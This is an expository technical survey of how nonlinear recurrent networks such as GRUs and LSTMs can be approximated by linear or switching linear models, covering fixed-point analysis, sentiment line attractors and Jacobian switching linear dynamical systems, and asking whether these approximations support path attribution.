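# Linear and piecewise-linear models of nonlinear recurrent networks, and whether they support path attribution

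## Why is it hard to trace how an input reaches the output of a nonlinear recurrent network?

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one element at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its state, from each step to the next. Write x_t for the input at step t and h_t for the state after that step. A fixed function F, the update, produces each new state from the old state and the current input:

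```
h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t)
```

The same F is applied at every step, so one network can process sequences of any length. Such networks had early successes in speech recognition and machine translation. *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling* (Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014) describes the traditional version, in which the state starts at zero and the update is h_t = g(W x_t + U h_{t-1}). W and U are matrices of learned weights, and g is a smooth, bounded function such as the hyperbolic tangent (tanh). The output is some function of the state, in the simplest case y_t = C h_t for a third matrix C.

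Suppose that such a network reads a film review word by word and outputs "negative" at the last word. We may want to know how much the word "dull" near the beginning contributed to that output, and through which units of the state its influence passed. A path attribution is the share of an output credited to one such route. If F is linear, the output is the sum of these shares. If F is nonlinear in the state, there is in general no such sum. The easiest way to see why is to start with the linear case and find where the sum fails once F is nonlinear.

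### Jacobians and affine maps

Take a state that consists of a single number, and leave out the input, so that h_t = tanh(2 h_{t-1}). The derivative of the new state with respect to the old one is 2(1 − h_t²). At h_{t-1} = 0 this equals 2, so a small push on the old state comes out twice as large. At h_{t-1} = 1 it is about 0.14, because the curve has flattened there, and most of the same push disappears. In between, at h_{t-1} = 0.25, the new state is 0.462 and the derivative is 1.573. The straight line that touches the curve at that point is

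```
h_t ≈ 1.573 h_{t-1} + 0.069
```

This function is a linear map plus a constant, which is called an affine map, and the constant is its offset. The line is exact at h_{t-1} = 0.25 and a good approximation nearby. At h_{t-1} = 1 it gives 1.64, but the true value is 0.96, and tanh never exceeds 1.

With many units, the derivative becomes a matrix. Entry (i, j) of the recurrent Jacobian is the derivative of unit i of the new state with respect to unit j of the old state. The input Jacobian contains the derivatives of the new state with respect to the current input. For the tanh network, these Jacobians are diag(1 − h_t²) U and diag(1 − h_t²) W, where diag(v) is the matrix with the vector v on its diagonal and the square applies unit by unit. Both depend on h_t, so they change with the state, whereas in a linear recurrence they are constant.

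### Unrolling a linear recurrence

Let the update be h_t = A h_{t-1} + B x_t with h_0 = 0. Substituting each step into the next gives

```
h_1 = B x_1
h_2 = A B x_1 + B x_2
h_3 = A A B x_1 + A B x_2 + B x_3
```

and so on: at step t there is one term for each input x_j, namely A^{t-j} B x_j. With one unit, A = 0.5, B = 1 and inputs 4, 2 and 1, the third state is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, and each input accounts for a third of it. With more units one can split the terms further. The entry of A A B that leads from input coordinate k to unit i is a sum over intermediate units m and l of A_il A_lm B_mk, and each summand is one route: from the input into unit m at step 1, to unit l at step 2, to unit i at step 3.

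These terms make good attributions because they add up exactly to the state, and also because the term for x_1 contains no other input. Set x_1 to zero and exactly that term vanishes, while the rest stay as they were. (If each step also adds an offset b_t, the expansion gains one term per offset, and those terms belong to no input in particular.)

Fixed matrices severely limit a recurrence, though. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, illustrate this with a task in which a model must copy certain tokens (the symbols of its input) that lie at random positions among filler. A recurrence with constant matrices cannot keep the wanted tokens while ignoring the rest, because its dynamics do not depend on the token. Their selective state-space model therefore computes the parameters of the recurrence from the current input. A step size Δ_t, which is a function of the input x_t, enters the transition matrix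 as exp(Δ_t A), so the input sets how fast the state decays.

The sum survives this change. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, unroll the selective recurrence into

```
h_t = Σ_j A(x_t) A(x_{t-1}) ... A(x_{j+1}) B(x_j) x_j
```

with j running from 1 to t, and read its coefficients as a kind of attention. There is still one term per input, and the terms still add up exactly. They are less independent than before. The term for x_1 now contains x_2 and everything after it, so a change to x_2 alters how much of x_1 gets through. But the term for x_j contains nothing from before step j, and anyone who has the inputs can compute every factor without knowing a single state.

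That last property also makes these models fast to train. Two successive affine steps combine into one, and the way a long chain of steps is grouped does not change the result, so a computer can combine neighbouring steps in pairs, then pairs of pairs, in a procedure called a parallel scan. *TIDES* (2026) lists Mamba-2 and Mamba-3 alongside the original as input-dependent recurrences that remain compatible with a parallel scan, and Zimerman, Ali and Wolf (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, write the recurrence of another model, Griffin, as the same kind of product. The exactness holds only for the recurrence within one layer, because real models stack many layers with nonlinear functions between them, and the x_t that a deep layer receives is no longer the original token.

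### Where the expansion fails

The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, dates from 2014 and adds gates to the recurrent network: vectors of numbers between 0 and 1 that scale other vectors. In the form that Chung and colleagues use,

```
z_t = σ(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t-1})             update gate
r_t = σ(W_r x_t + U_r h_{t-1})             reset gate
c_t = tanh(W x_t + U (r_t ⊙ h_{t-1}))      candidate state
h_t = (1 − z_t) ⊙ h_{t-1} + z_t ⊙ c_t      new state
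```

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors unit by unit. Where the update gate is near 0, a unit keeps its old value; where it is near 1, the candidate replaces that value. A reset gate near 0 makes the candidate come out as if x_t were the first symbol of the sequence.

Gating can greatly improve a recurrent network's performance. Chung and colleagues compared networks of similar size on two speech datasets and four music datasets. On one of the speech datasets, the average negative log-probability on test data (lower is better) was 7.62 for the tanh network and 0.88 for the GRU. The differences on the music datasets were small.

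The last line of the GRU looks like a linear recurrence with the matrix diag(1 − z_t) and the offset z_t ⊙ c_t. Feng, Tung and colleagues (2024) point out this resemblance in *Were RNNs All We Needed?*, but they also note that z_t and c_t depend on h_{t-1}. The coefficients therefore can't be computed without first knowing the states that the recurrence is meant to compute. The same is true of the long short-term memory unit (LSTM), an older gated design.

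One can of course run the network, record the gates and candidates, and unroll anyway. After two steps,

```
h_2 = (1 − z_2) ⊙ z_1 ⊙ c_1 + z_2 ⊙ c_2
```

and it is tempting to credit the left-hand term to x_1 and the right-hand one to x_2. A GRU with one unit shows what goes wrong. Let its update gate be σ(4 h_{t-1}) and its candidate tanh(x_t), and let both inputs be 1. The state after the first step is 0.381, which pushes the gate at the second step to 0.821. The two terms are then 0.068 and 0.625, and h_2 is 0.693. Now set x_1 to zero. The gate at the second step falls back to 0.5 and h_2 drops to 0.381. Removing x_1 has cost 0.313, more than four times the 0.068 that stood to its credit, and the term that supposedly belonged to x_2 has shrunk from 0.625 to 0.381 although x_2 is the same as before.

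The same thing happens with sequences of any length. The term for x_j is z_j ⊙ c_j times all the later factors (1 − z_k), and each of those gates depends on the whole sequence up to its own step, including the inputs before x_j. In a selective state-space model, by contrast, a later input's term does not depend on earlier inputs. Splitting the gates into shares for each input does not solve the problem, because σ(a + b) is not σ(a) + σ(b), so the part of a gate's value due to x_1 cannot be separated from the rest.

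Differentiating the update does catch the influence that runs through the gates, at least for small changes. The recurrent Jacobian of the GRU is

```
J_t = diag(1 − z_t)
    + diag(z_t ⊙ (1 − z_t) ⊙ (c_t − h_{t-1})) U_z
    + diag(z_t ⊙ (1 − c_t²)) U [ diag(r_t) + diag(r_t ⊙ (1 − r_t) ⊙ h_{t-1}) U_r ]
```

The top line is the part of the old state that the unit carries over. The line with U_z is the old state's effect on the update gate, and the bottom line is its effect on the candidate, both directly and through the reset gate. Holding the gates at their recorded values removes the terms with U_z and U_r, which gives a different linear model of the same step. Either way, the matrix depends on h_{t-1}, and through it on every earlier input.

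One response is to build a different network. Feng and colleagues remove h_{t-1} from the GRU's update gate and candidate, and drop the reset gate and the tanh, to get minGRU, with z_t = σ(W_z x_t) and c_t = W x_t. For fixed inputs, its recurrence is affine in the hidden state. They report that minGRU rivals recent models on a range of tasks, but acknowledge theoretical concerns about what such models can compute. This doesn't help someone who already has a trained GRU and wants to know how it works.

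Sun and Lu (2022), in *Implicit N-grams Induced by Recurrence*, approximate the network by expanding its update to first order around the zero state. This gives h_t ≈ F(0, x_t) + A(x_t) h_{t-1}, where A(x_t) is the recurrent Jacobian at h = 0. Like a selective model, the approximation unrolls into one term for each run of words that ends at the current position. The discarded higher-order terms are small only if the state is small. Sun and Lu note that every step introduces an approximation error, which they propose to limit with regularization during training.

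They also trained models of the truncated form from scratch. On the Penn Treebank, a standard language-modelling dataset, the version derived from the GRU reached a test perplexity (lower is better) of 111.1, against 110.1 for the GRU itself. On the larger Wikitext-2, it reached 140.2 against 136.8. So a sum of this kind can predict text nearly as well as a GRU. But these models learned their own weights, so the similar scores are weak evidence that an ordinary GRU makes its predictions in this way.

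### Path expansion in transformers

The wish for a sum of paths comes largely from work on transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out to reverse-engineer very small ones. In a transformer each layer adds its output to a running vector at every token position, so a model with a single layer of attention is a product of three factors: a matrix W_E that turns tokens into vectors, the layer, and a matrix W_U that turns vectors into scores for the next token. Multiplying out gives

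```
W_U (I + Σ_h H_h) W_E = W_U W_E + Σ_h W_U H_h W_E
```

where I is the identity and H_h is the action of attention head h, one of several units that work side by side in the layer. Each term is a path from input to output, either straight through or by way of one head. Elhage and colleagues named the trick path expansion. It let them read off which earlier token raises the score of which next token, and they judged 10 of the 12 heads in one model to be largely engaged in copying. With two layers the expansion gains terms that pass through one head and then another.

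Attention is nonlinear only in how it computes its weights. At each position, a head computes a set of weights over the current and earlier positions, called the attention pattern. It then applies a fixed matrix to the vectors at those positions and adds up the results in proportion to the weights. Elhage and colleagues suggest running the model once to record the patterns and again with those patterns held fixed, which makes the output scores a linear function of the tokens. They left out layer normalization, a rescaling step, and the MLP layers that sit between attention layers in ordinary transformers. The activation function in the MLP layers prevents the same approach from working there. The patterns also need explaining, since those in the second layer depend on the output of the first layer's heads. A GRU has a similar problem, but its chain of dependences grows with every time step,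 while a transformer's is as long as its number of layers.

### Linear replacements

Three families of methods replace a nonlinear recurrent update with linear maps, though not always for attribution. A Jacobian switching linear dynamical system (JSLDS) is trained alongside the network and switches between several linear systems whose matrices are Jacobians of that network. A piecewise-linear recurrent neural network (PLRNN) uses units such as the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero, so its update is a single affine map within each region of the state space. Newton-type algorithms such as DEER start with a guess for all the states in a sequence, linearize the update around each state, solve the resulting linear recurrence, and repeat the last two steps until the states stop changing.

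Each of these three families can give a sequence of affine maps, h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + b_t, one per time step, that reproduces, exactly or nearly, the states a network visits on one particular input. Any such sequence can be unrolled into a sum of paths. The one-unit GRU with its recorded gates could be unrolled this way too, and its sum was correct to the last digit, but the contribution it assigned to x_1 was off by a factor of four. The question for all three families is therefore whether a linear model that is right for one trajectory also gives path attributions that can be trusted.

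## What does linearizing a trained network around its fixed points show?

Linearizing a network is simplest at a state that it does not leave. A fixed point is a state h* that the update returns unchanged while the input keeps some constant value x*, so that F(h*, x*) = h*. Close to such a point the first-order expansion of the update has no offset:

```
h_t − h* ≈ J (h_{t-1} − h*)
```

Here J is the recurrent Jacobian at the fixed point h*. Near h*, the same J applies at every step, so k steps multiply the displacement from h* by J^k. Elsewhere, the state changes after one step, so the next step requires a new Jacobian.

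The one-unit network h_t = tanh(2 h_{t-1}) has three fixed points: 0, 0.958 and −0.958. The derivative at 0 is 2, so states near 0 move away from it. At 0.958 and −0.958 the derivative is 0.166, so a small displacement shrinks to about a sixth of its size at each step. These fixed points and derivatives are enough to show that the network stores one bit, since any positive starting state ends up at 0.958 and any negative one at −0.958.

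### How the search works

With hundreds of units, nobody can read the fixed points off a graph. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, find them by numerical optimization. They define

```
q(h) = ½ |F(h, x*) − h|²
```

which is half the squared distance that the state moves in one step, and which equals zero only at a fixed point. (Their own networks run in continuous time, where the velocity of the state takes the place of F(h, x*) − h, but they see no difficulty in applying the method to discrete steps.) An optimizer then adjusts h, while the weights stay as they are, until q stops falling.

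Because q can have many local minima, the result of each minimization depends on where it starts. Sussillo and Barak run the network on its task, pick states at random from those it visits, and start a separate minimization from each. This keeps the search in the part of the state space that the network uses. The search also finds saddles, which attract the state along some directions and repel it along others. Simulation misses them, because running the network until it settles finds only stable fixed points, and running it backwards finds only fixed points that repel the state in every direction.

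Some minimizations end at a slow point, where q is small but not zero. Sussillo and Barak argue that linearizing also makes sense there if, for a displacement δ, the linear term Jδ is larger than both the leftover motion at the point and the second-order term of the expansion. This means δ can be neither too small nor too large, whereas at a fixed point the leftover motion is zero, so small displacements qualify.

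The last step is to compute the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of J at each point. An eigenvector is a direction that J only stretches or shrinks, and its eigenvalue is the factor. A displacement along a direction with eigenvalue 0.5 halves at each step, and one with an eigenvalue above 1 grows. If the eigenvalue is close to 1, the displacement persists, which is how a network can remember something. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs and describe rotation.

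Sussillo and Barak tried this on a network of 1,000 units that had learned to remember three bits, each set by brief input pulses. From 600 starting states they found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of the bits. Two had four unstable directions and no obvious role, and the other 16 were saddles with a single unstable direction. To check that the network uses the saddles, they took one transition between memories and raised the input pulse in small steps from 0 to 1. As the pulse grew, the trajectories came closer to a saddle and then crossed to the new memory.

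A 100-unit network had to output the average of the last two pulses, so it needed to hold two numbers, and it had a two-dimensional sheet of slow points. They also replaced this network with a sequence of linear systems, using the Jacobian at the closest slow point at each moment. The mean squared error was 0.0067 for storing a new pulse and 0.074 for moving the older value into second place.

### What the theory guarantees

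The usual justification for linearizing around a fixed point is the Hartman–Grobman theorem, which applies when the point is hyperbolic. For an update in discrete steps, this means that J is invertible and has no eigenvalue with absolute value 1. Near such a point, a continuous, reversible change of coordinates turns the trajectories of the nonlinear update into those of the linear map J. The linear model therefore correctly predicts whether nearby states approach the point or leave it, and along how many dimensions.

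This guarantee is qualitative. The theorem doesn't give the size of the neighbourhood, and the change of coordinates can distort distances. For example, the updates h → 0.5h and h → 0.9h are equivalent under the theorem because both shrink the state towards zero without changing its sign, but after ten steps the first reduces a displacement of 1 to 0.001 and the second reduces it to 0.35. The theorem therefore doesn't determine how much of an early input survives.

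At a non-hyperbolic fixed point, the linearization isn't guaranteed to match even the qualitative behavior of the network nearby. If an eigenvalue is 1, the linear term leaves a displacement along its eigenvector unchanged, so the smaller terms that the linearization discards determine what happens to it. For example, h → h − h³ and h → h + h³ both have derivative 1 at zero, but small displacements die out under the first and grow under the second.

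Memory tasks tend to produce such points. A network that has to hold a continuous quantity, such as a running total, needs a continuous range of states in which it can rest. One solution is a line attractor, a line of fixed points that nearby states converge to. Neighbouring points on the line stay where they are, so the displacement between them stays constant, and J has an eigenvalue of 1 in that direction. Trained networks only approximate this, with eigenvalues such as 0.999. They may also have slow points instead of fixed points, and the theorem does not cover slow points. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, acknowledge this gap in the theory but report that it has not seemed to cause major problems in practice.

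### Sentiment as a sum of word effects

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) applied the method to natural text in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*. They trained LSTMs, GRUs, tanh networks and update gate RNNs (a simpler gated design) to classify reviews as positive or negative. They used 50,000 film reviews from IMDB, 500,000 user reviews from Yelp, and the 11,855 sentences of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. Their main example is an LSTM trained on Yelp.

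With the input set to zero, they minimized q from many visited states and kept the points where it fell below 10⁻⁸, about 500 for each architecture. These points lay along a one-dimensional curve aligned with the weights that turn the state into a prediction. When the LSTM started from a state visited in testing and received no input, its state nearly stopped changing within a few steps. During a review, words such as "amazing" moved the state towards one end of the curve and words such as "horrible" towards the other, while neutral words did little. At the fixed points, one eigenvalue was close to 1, which corresponds to a memory of about 1,000 words. The next two correspond to about 100 words, and the average Yelp review has about 175.

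The step that matters most for attribution comes next. If the state starts at a fixed point h* and the linear model at h* holds for the whole review, the final state is

```
h_T − h* ≈ Σ_t J^(T−t) J_inp x_t
```

where J_inp is the input Jacobian at h* and x_t is the vector that represents word t. As in any linear recurrence with fixed matrices, each word has a separate term. Eigenvectors split each term further, into

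```
J^k J_inp x = Σ_a λ_a^k r_a (l_a · J_inp x)
```

with k = T − t. The number l_a · J_inp x measures how strongly the word excites mode a (l_a is a left eigenvector of J), λ_a^k is the fraction that survives k steps, and r_a is the direction in which the mode appears in the state. This is an early path attribution in a nonlinear gated network, with routes that run through modes instead of single units. Maheswaranathan and colleagues keep only the slowest mode. Its eigenvalue is about 1, so the position of a word hardly matters and each word has a fixed score. They conclude that in nearly all cases the networks mainly count positive and negative words.

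The sum is exact for the linear model, so its usefulness depends on how well that model follows the LSTM. Maheswaranathan and colleagues gave both models the same state and word, linearized at the nearest fixed point, and compared the next states. The error was around 10% of the length of the state vector. The state may move by much less than its own length in one step, so a model that predicted no movement could also score well on this measure. Over many steps the errors accumulated and the trajectories diverged. The linearized LSTM also classified reviews much worse than the original. A linear model trained directly on the task came within about 3% of the LSTM, so a linear recurrence can do the task fairly well, even though the linear approximation to this LSTM does not.

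Accuracy scores give some independent support to the word-counting account. A bag-of-words model, which adds up a fixed weight for each word, scored 93.37% on Yelp, compared with 95.05% for the LSTM and 95.84% for the GRU. On IMDB, it beat all four recurrent networks. The gated networks' higher accuracy on Yelp means they must do more than count words, and Maheswaranathan and colleagues suspected that this involved phrases like "not bad".

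### What "not" does to the next word

A first-order expansion at h* cannot represent negation. It contains a term for the state and a term for the input but no product of the two, and "not" works through such a product: it changes the state, and the changed state alters what "bad" does. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, therefore linearize at two kinds of points. For the slow accumulation of evidence they still use fixed points on the line attractor. For a modifier such as "not" they start from a fixed point h*, feed in the word, and expand around the state h_mod that results, in the input only:

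```
h_t ≈ F(h_mod, 0) + J_inp(h_mod) x_t
```

The difference between J_inp(h_mod) and J_inp(h*) measures how much a word changes the network's response to the word after it.

They computed this difference for the 10,000 most common words in a GRU trained on Yelp. Most words changed the input Jacobian very little. The words with large effects included "not", "never", "very", "definitely" and, less obviously, "two" and "poisoning". After "not", positive words raised the predicted sentiment less or lowered it, and negative words lowered it less or raised it. "Extremely" amplified the effects of both positive and negative words. These modifiers pushed the state off the line attractor, and it returned over five to ten steps. Two directions accounted for 96.2% of the variance in where the modifiers sent the state, and displacements along them decayed with average time constants of 2.6 and 4.3 words.

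Maheswaranathan and Sussillo also removed the component of the state along the modifier directions at every step. The network lost its sensitivity to context but kept adding up sentiment. This is better evidence than the linear fit alone because it shows that the GRU itself depends on those directions.

A compact formula captures the change in the input Jacobian:

```
J_inp(h_mod) ≈ J_inp(h*) + Σ_p ((h_mod − h*) · m_p) A_p
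```

Each m_p is a direction in the state space and each A_p is a fixed matrix. One such term captures 83% of the variation across modifiers, two capture 96% and three capture 98%. Adding exponentially decaying modifier effects based on this pattern, along with extra weight for words at the beginning and end of a review, raised a bag-of-words model's accuracy on Yelp from 93.57% to 95.63%. This closed about 90% of the gap to the GRU's 95.84%. The comparison covers only overall accuracy, and the extended model learned its own weights from the labels, so it need not agree with the GRU on any particular review. On IMDB the extended model scored 90.75%, above the GRU's 89.63%.

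The formula also shows where adding up separate word effects fails, because it multiplies a displacement caused by one word by the vector of another. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo illustrate this with a toy language in which "bad" scores −1 and "not bad" scores +1. Deleting "not" lowers the score by 2, and deleting "bad" lowers it by 1, because "not" alone scores 0. The two effects add up to 3, but the phrase scores only 1, and any division of that point between the words is a convention.

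### Practical faults

Smith and colleagues identify three drawbacks of the procedure. First, it needs a separate optimization after training. The 2020 study ran this optimization from 10,000 starting states, but because q isn't convex, no number of starts guarantees finding every point that matters. Second, the search returns a collection of fixed points without a rule for which one governs a given state. Third, the linear model's errors build up when it runs on its own output.

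The one-unit network shows how the last two problems combine. From a starting state of 0.25, its true states are 0.462, 0.728, 0.897 and 0.946. The linear model at the nearest fixed point, 0, doubles the state at each step, giving 0.5, 1, 2 and 4. It is 8% off after one step and more than 300% off after four. Switching at each step to the model at the nearest fixed point gives 0.5, 0.881, 0.945 and 0.955, because the model at 0.958 applies from the second step onwards. The final state is then within 1% of the true value, but the influence of the starting state is understated by a factor of 13. The fraction of a small change in the starting state that survives to step four is the product of the derivatives along the way, which is 0.121 for the true network and 2 × 0.166³, or about 0.009, for the switching model.

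The common workaround is to linearize around the nearest fixed point. Smith and colleagues did this when they tested the standard method on a three-bit memory task, but the linear model diverged unless they reset it to the true state at every step. Their alternative, the JSLDS, learns during training which point to expand around.

### Recent use and criticism

The procedure is still widely used. The survey *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) credits it with showing that networks trained on the same task can have very different weights but the same arrangement of fixed points. *JEDI* (2026) uses fixed points to check whether a model that infers neural dynamics from data recovers the structure of a known network. In *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network* (2025), the researchers collected about 1,000 slow points from each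 memory period of a task and computed eigenvalues at the 100 slowest.

Language tasks are harder to analyze this way because the input changes at every word and a fixed point exists only for a constant input. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) splits the problem into finding fixed points under constant input, analyzing the linear systems around them, and working out how changing inputs affect the dynamics. It finds both stable fixed points and saddles in its networks, which were trained to sort user requests into seven classes.

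*Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026) tracks how the fixed point moves in the Continuous Thought Machine, a recurrent image classifier that updates its state over a series of internal ticks. At each tick the current conditions define an attracting fixed point, and the state trails it by about one tick. An untrained control machine also had attracting fixed points, so finding them is no evidence that training created them.

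In *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025) criticize the threshold for a slow point as subjective. Thresholds do vary between studies. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) accepts a point when q is below 10⁻¹⁰, whereas Sussillo and Barak went up to 10⁻⁴ in their averaging task, though Maheswaranathan and colleagues reported similar results with other thresholds. Marraffa and colleagues also hold that linear approximations are valid only around fixed points, not slow points, which contradicts Sussillo and Barak. Much of this disagreement is about the time span. The state drifts so little near a slow point that a linear model can serve for the length of a task, but the model can't reliably predict where the state eventually goes.

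Their third objection is that a region where the linear model holds cannot contain two separate fixed points, so no single linear model can describe a choice between two outcomes. They propose fitting a polynomial model to the motion on a low-dimensional curved surface that extends from a fixed point and attracts nearby trajectories. They tested this on a 100-unit network that must report the sign of one of two signals, depending on a context cue. Earlier work had explained this network with a line attractor, along which the signal pushes the state. Marraffa and colleagues instead find two stable fixed points while the signal is on, one for each answer, with an unstable one between them. The signal moves the unstable point, and the answer depends on which side of it the state starts on. At one signal strength, the input pushed the state towards the wrong answer, but the network still reached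 the right one. An attribution that added up such pushes would have given that input the wrong sign.

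## How does a Jacobian switching linear dynamical system work, and how closely does it follow the network?

A single linear model cannot describe a choice between two outcomes, as Marraffa and colleagues object, but several can if a rule determines which one applies at each step. Engineers have worked with such models since at least 1970. The JSLDS is a model of this kind that builds its linear systems from the Jacobians of a recurrent network.

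### Switching between linear systems

A switching linear dynamical system (SLDS) contains K linear systems. One of them is active at each step, and its number s_t, the regime, selects the matrices for that step:

```
h_t = A[s_t] h_{t-1} + V[s_t] x_t + b[s_t] + noise
```

The state h_t is usually hidden. Researchers observe a series y_t, such as the activity of some neurons, whose expected value is a function of h_t. A fitting algorithm estimates the states, regimes and matrices together. In the basic model, the probability of each next regime depends only on the current regime. For example, if regime 2 is active now, regime 3 might come next with probability 0.1, whatever the value of h_t.

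The user normally has to find a good K, the number of regimes, by trial and error. *Bayesian Nonparametric Inference of Switching Linear Dynamical Systems* (Fox, Sudderth and colleagues, 2010) presents a method that learns this number from the data, and tests it on honey bee dances, a Brazilian stock index and tracking a maneuvering target.

A fixed table of probabilities suits a recurrent network badly, because what such a network does next depends on where its state is. *Recurrent switching linear dynamical systems* (2016) introduced a model in which the probability of each regime depends on the state, and on any external inputs, through a logistic regression. Without inputs it has the form

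```
p(s_t = j) ∝ exp(w_j · h_{t-1} + r_j)
```

where w_j is a learned vector and r_j depends on the previous regime. The vectors w_j divide the state space into regions with straight boundaries, and one linear system dominates in each region. Without the noise, the update becomes a piecewise-linear function of the state, as *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) shows.

Neuroscientists fit the recurrent SLDS to brain recordings, where the true update is unknown and the matrices have to be estimated from data. *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state* fits one to neurons in mice, with the distance between two animals and the angle at which one faced the other as inputs. A trained recurrent network is easier to model because its update F is known. Its Jacobians can be computed at any point, and its fixed points can take the place of the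 regimes. The remaining problem is choosing which point to use at each step.

### The expansion network

Smith and colleagues train a second, smaller network to make this decision. The JSLDS has its own state a_t, which is the same size as h_t. At each step the expansion network E, which has two layers, turns the previous state into a vector e_t, the expansion point. The state then moves according to the recurrent network's two Jacobians at that point:

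```
e_t = E(a_{t-1})
a_t = e_t + J(e_t) (a_{t-1} − e_t) + J_inp(e_t) (x_t − x*)
```

The constant x* is either zero or the value of a cue that stays on for the whole trial. After training, the JSLDS runs from only a starting state and the inputs, without using h_t.

In the one-unit network h_t = tanh(2 h_{t-1}), suppose a_{t-1} is 0.8 and E returns the fixed point 0.958. The derivative at 0.958 is 0.166, so the new state is 0.958 + 0.166 × (0.8 − 0.958), or about 0.93. The true value is tanh(1.6), or about 0.92, so the JSLDS is off by 1%. The derivative is much less accurate, as it was for the model that switched to the nearest fixed point. The true derivative at 0.8 is 0.301, which is 1.8 times the value the JSLDS uses.

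The first term in a full first-order expansion of F is F(e_t, x*), but the JSLDS uses e_t instead. The two are equal when e_t is a fixed point. At any other point, the JSLDS leaves out the motion F(e_t, x*) − e_t at every step, so it can follow the network over a long trial only if E returns points that barely move under F.

The JSLDS also needs far fewer parameters per regime than an ordinary SLDS. With a state of 100 numbers, each regime of an SLDS needs 10,000 parameters for its recurrent matrix alone, whereas the JSLDS computes all its matrices from the weights of F. E can return as many different points as the task requires, including a continuous line of them, so there is no need to choose the number of regimes K.

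Like any sequence of affine maps, the JSLDS unrolls into a sum. The term for input x_t in the final state a_T is

```
J(e_T) J(e_{T-1}) ... J(e_{t+1}) J_inp(e_t) (x_t − x*)
```

Each e_t depends on every earlier input, as a GRU's gates do, so changing an early input can alter the terms of later inputs.

How much this matters depends on E. If E returns the same point for a whole neighbourhood of states, a small change to an input leaves every e_t unchanged, and a_T changes by exactly the amount the sum predicts. If the change is large enough to move the state into another neighbourhood, the prediction fails. The sum also doesn't capture how E, itself a nonlinear network, picks its points.

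### The four parts of the loss

Training adjusts the weights θ of the recurrent network and the weights φ of the expansion network together. The loss has four parts:

```
L = λ_RNN L_RNN(θ) + λ_JSLDS L_JSLDS(θ, φ)
    + λ_e Σ_t |e_t − F(e_t, x*)|²
    + λ_a Σ_t |a_t − h_t|²
```

L_RNN is the recurrent network's error on the task. L_JSLDS is the error on the same task when the output comes from a_t instead of h_t, so each system learns to solve the task without the other. The sum with weight λ_e is zero only when every expansion point is a fixed point. Sussillo and Barak minimize the same quantity, up to a factor of two, in their search for fixed points, but here it is minimized during training. The sum with weight λ_a pulls a_t and h_t together.

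Smith and colleagues advise giving λ_e priority, because the method loses its main purpose if the expansion points aren't close to fixed or slow points. They set λ_e to 100 and λ_a to 10 or 20 in all three experiments. Both task weights were 1, except in the memory task, where setting λ_RNN to 3 slightly improved both systems.

Both systems use θ, so every part of the loss changes the recurrent network. Gradient descent can shrink the gap between a_t and h_t by finding better expansion points or by changing F until it behaves more like its linearization. Smith and colleagues intend this change to F, and they describe the trained network as one that computes with its first-order terms, if possible.

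### Memory, integration and reaching

For their two synthetic tasks, Smith and colleagues measured the linear model's relative error, which is the distance between its state and the recurrent network's state, divided by the length of the network's state vector. They averaged this error over all time steps of held-out trials and repeated each experiment from 10 random initializations.

The baseline used the standard method of linearizing around the nearest fixed or slow point, applied to a network trained only on the task. It predicted one step at a time from the network's true state, whereas the JSLDS ran through whole trials on its own.

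In the first task, a GRU with 100 units had to remember three bits over 25 steps. At each step, each of three channels carried −1, 0 or +1 with equal probability, and the network had to output the last nonzero value on each channel. In the input, the pair [1, 0] encoded −1, [0, 0] encoded 0 and [0, 1] encoded +1.

This coding matters because the JSLDS is linear in the input. Suppose a channel holds +1. Another +1 must leave the output unchanged, and a −1 must lower it by 2. No linear function of a single number can do both, because if −1 lowers the output by 2, +1 raises it by 2. With a pair of numbers, J_inp can respond to one and ignore the other. Smith and colleagues say they recoded the task for this reason, because they were interested in nonlinear dynamics rather than nonlinear responses to the input.

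The mean relative error (± standard deviation over the 10 runs) was 0.290 ± 0.021 for the standard method and 0.036 ± 0.004 for the JSLDS. The JSLDS used eight clusters of expansion points, one for each combination of the three bits, and the linearizations within a cluster were almost identical.

The input Jacobians at these clusters explain why the network responds to some pulses and not others. When the network holds −1, +1 and −1, only a +1 on the first channel, a −1 on the second or a +1 on the third noticeably affects the output. The other three possible pulses repeat the stored values, and J_inp at that cluster almost cancels them.

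In the second task, a tanh network with 128 units received two streams of noise, labelled motion and color, along with a constant cue indicating one of them. It had to output the running total of the cued stream over 25 steps. The relative error was 0.3854 ± 0.0378 for the standard method and 0.0091 ± 0.0004 for the JSLDS.

The expansion points formed two lines, one for each cue. The recurrent Jacobian had a single eigenvalue of 1 and its other modes decayed quickly, so the network kept a running total along one direction. The left eigenvector for that direction, which measures how much of an input enters the total, was aligned with the cued stream and nearly perpendicular to the other. For a given cue, the correct output is a sum of inputs, so this task suits a linear model about as well as any task could.

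In both comparisons, the baseline has an advantage because it starts each step from the true state. The JSLDS has a different advantage because Smith and colleagues scored the standard method against a network trained only on the task, and the JSLDS against a network also trained to stay close to the JSLDS. The published errors therefore do not show how much of the gain came from better expansion points and how much from a more linear network. Applying the standard method to the second kind of network would have separated the two.

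The third experiment used recordings from 202 neurons in a monkey reaching through mazes, across 2,296 trials and 108 reaching conditions. Each trial lasted 900 milliseconds, divided into 180 steps. Smith and colleagues built the JSLDS into LFADS, an autoencoder that infers the hidden dynamics behind recorded spikes. LFADS normally generates each trial by running a GRU from an inferred starting state. They replaced this GRU with a 100-unit GRU and a JSLDS trained together.

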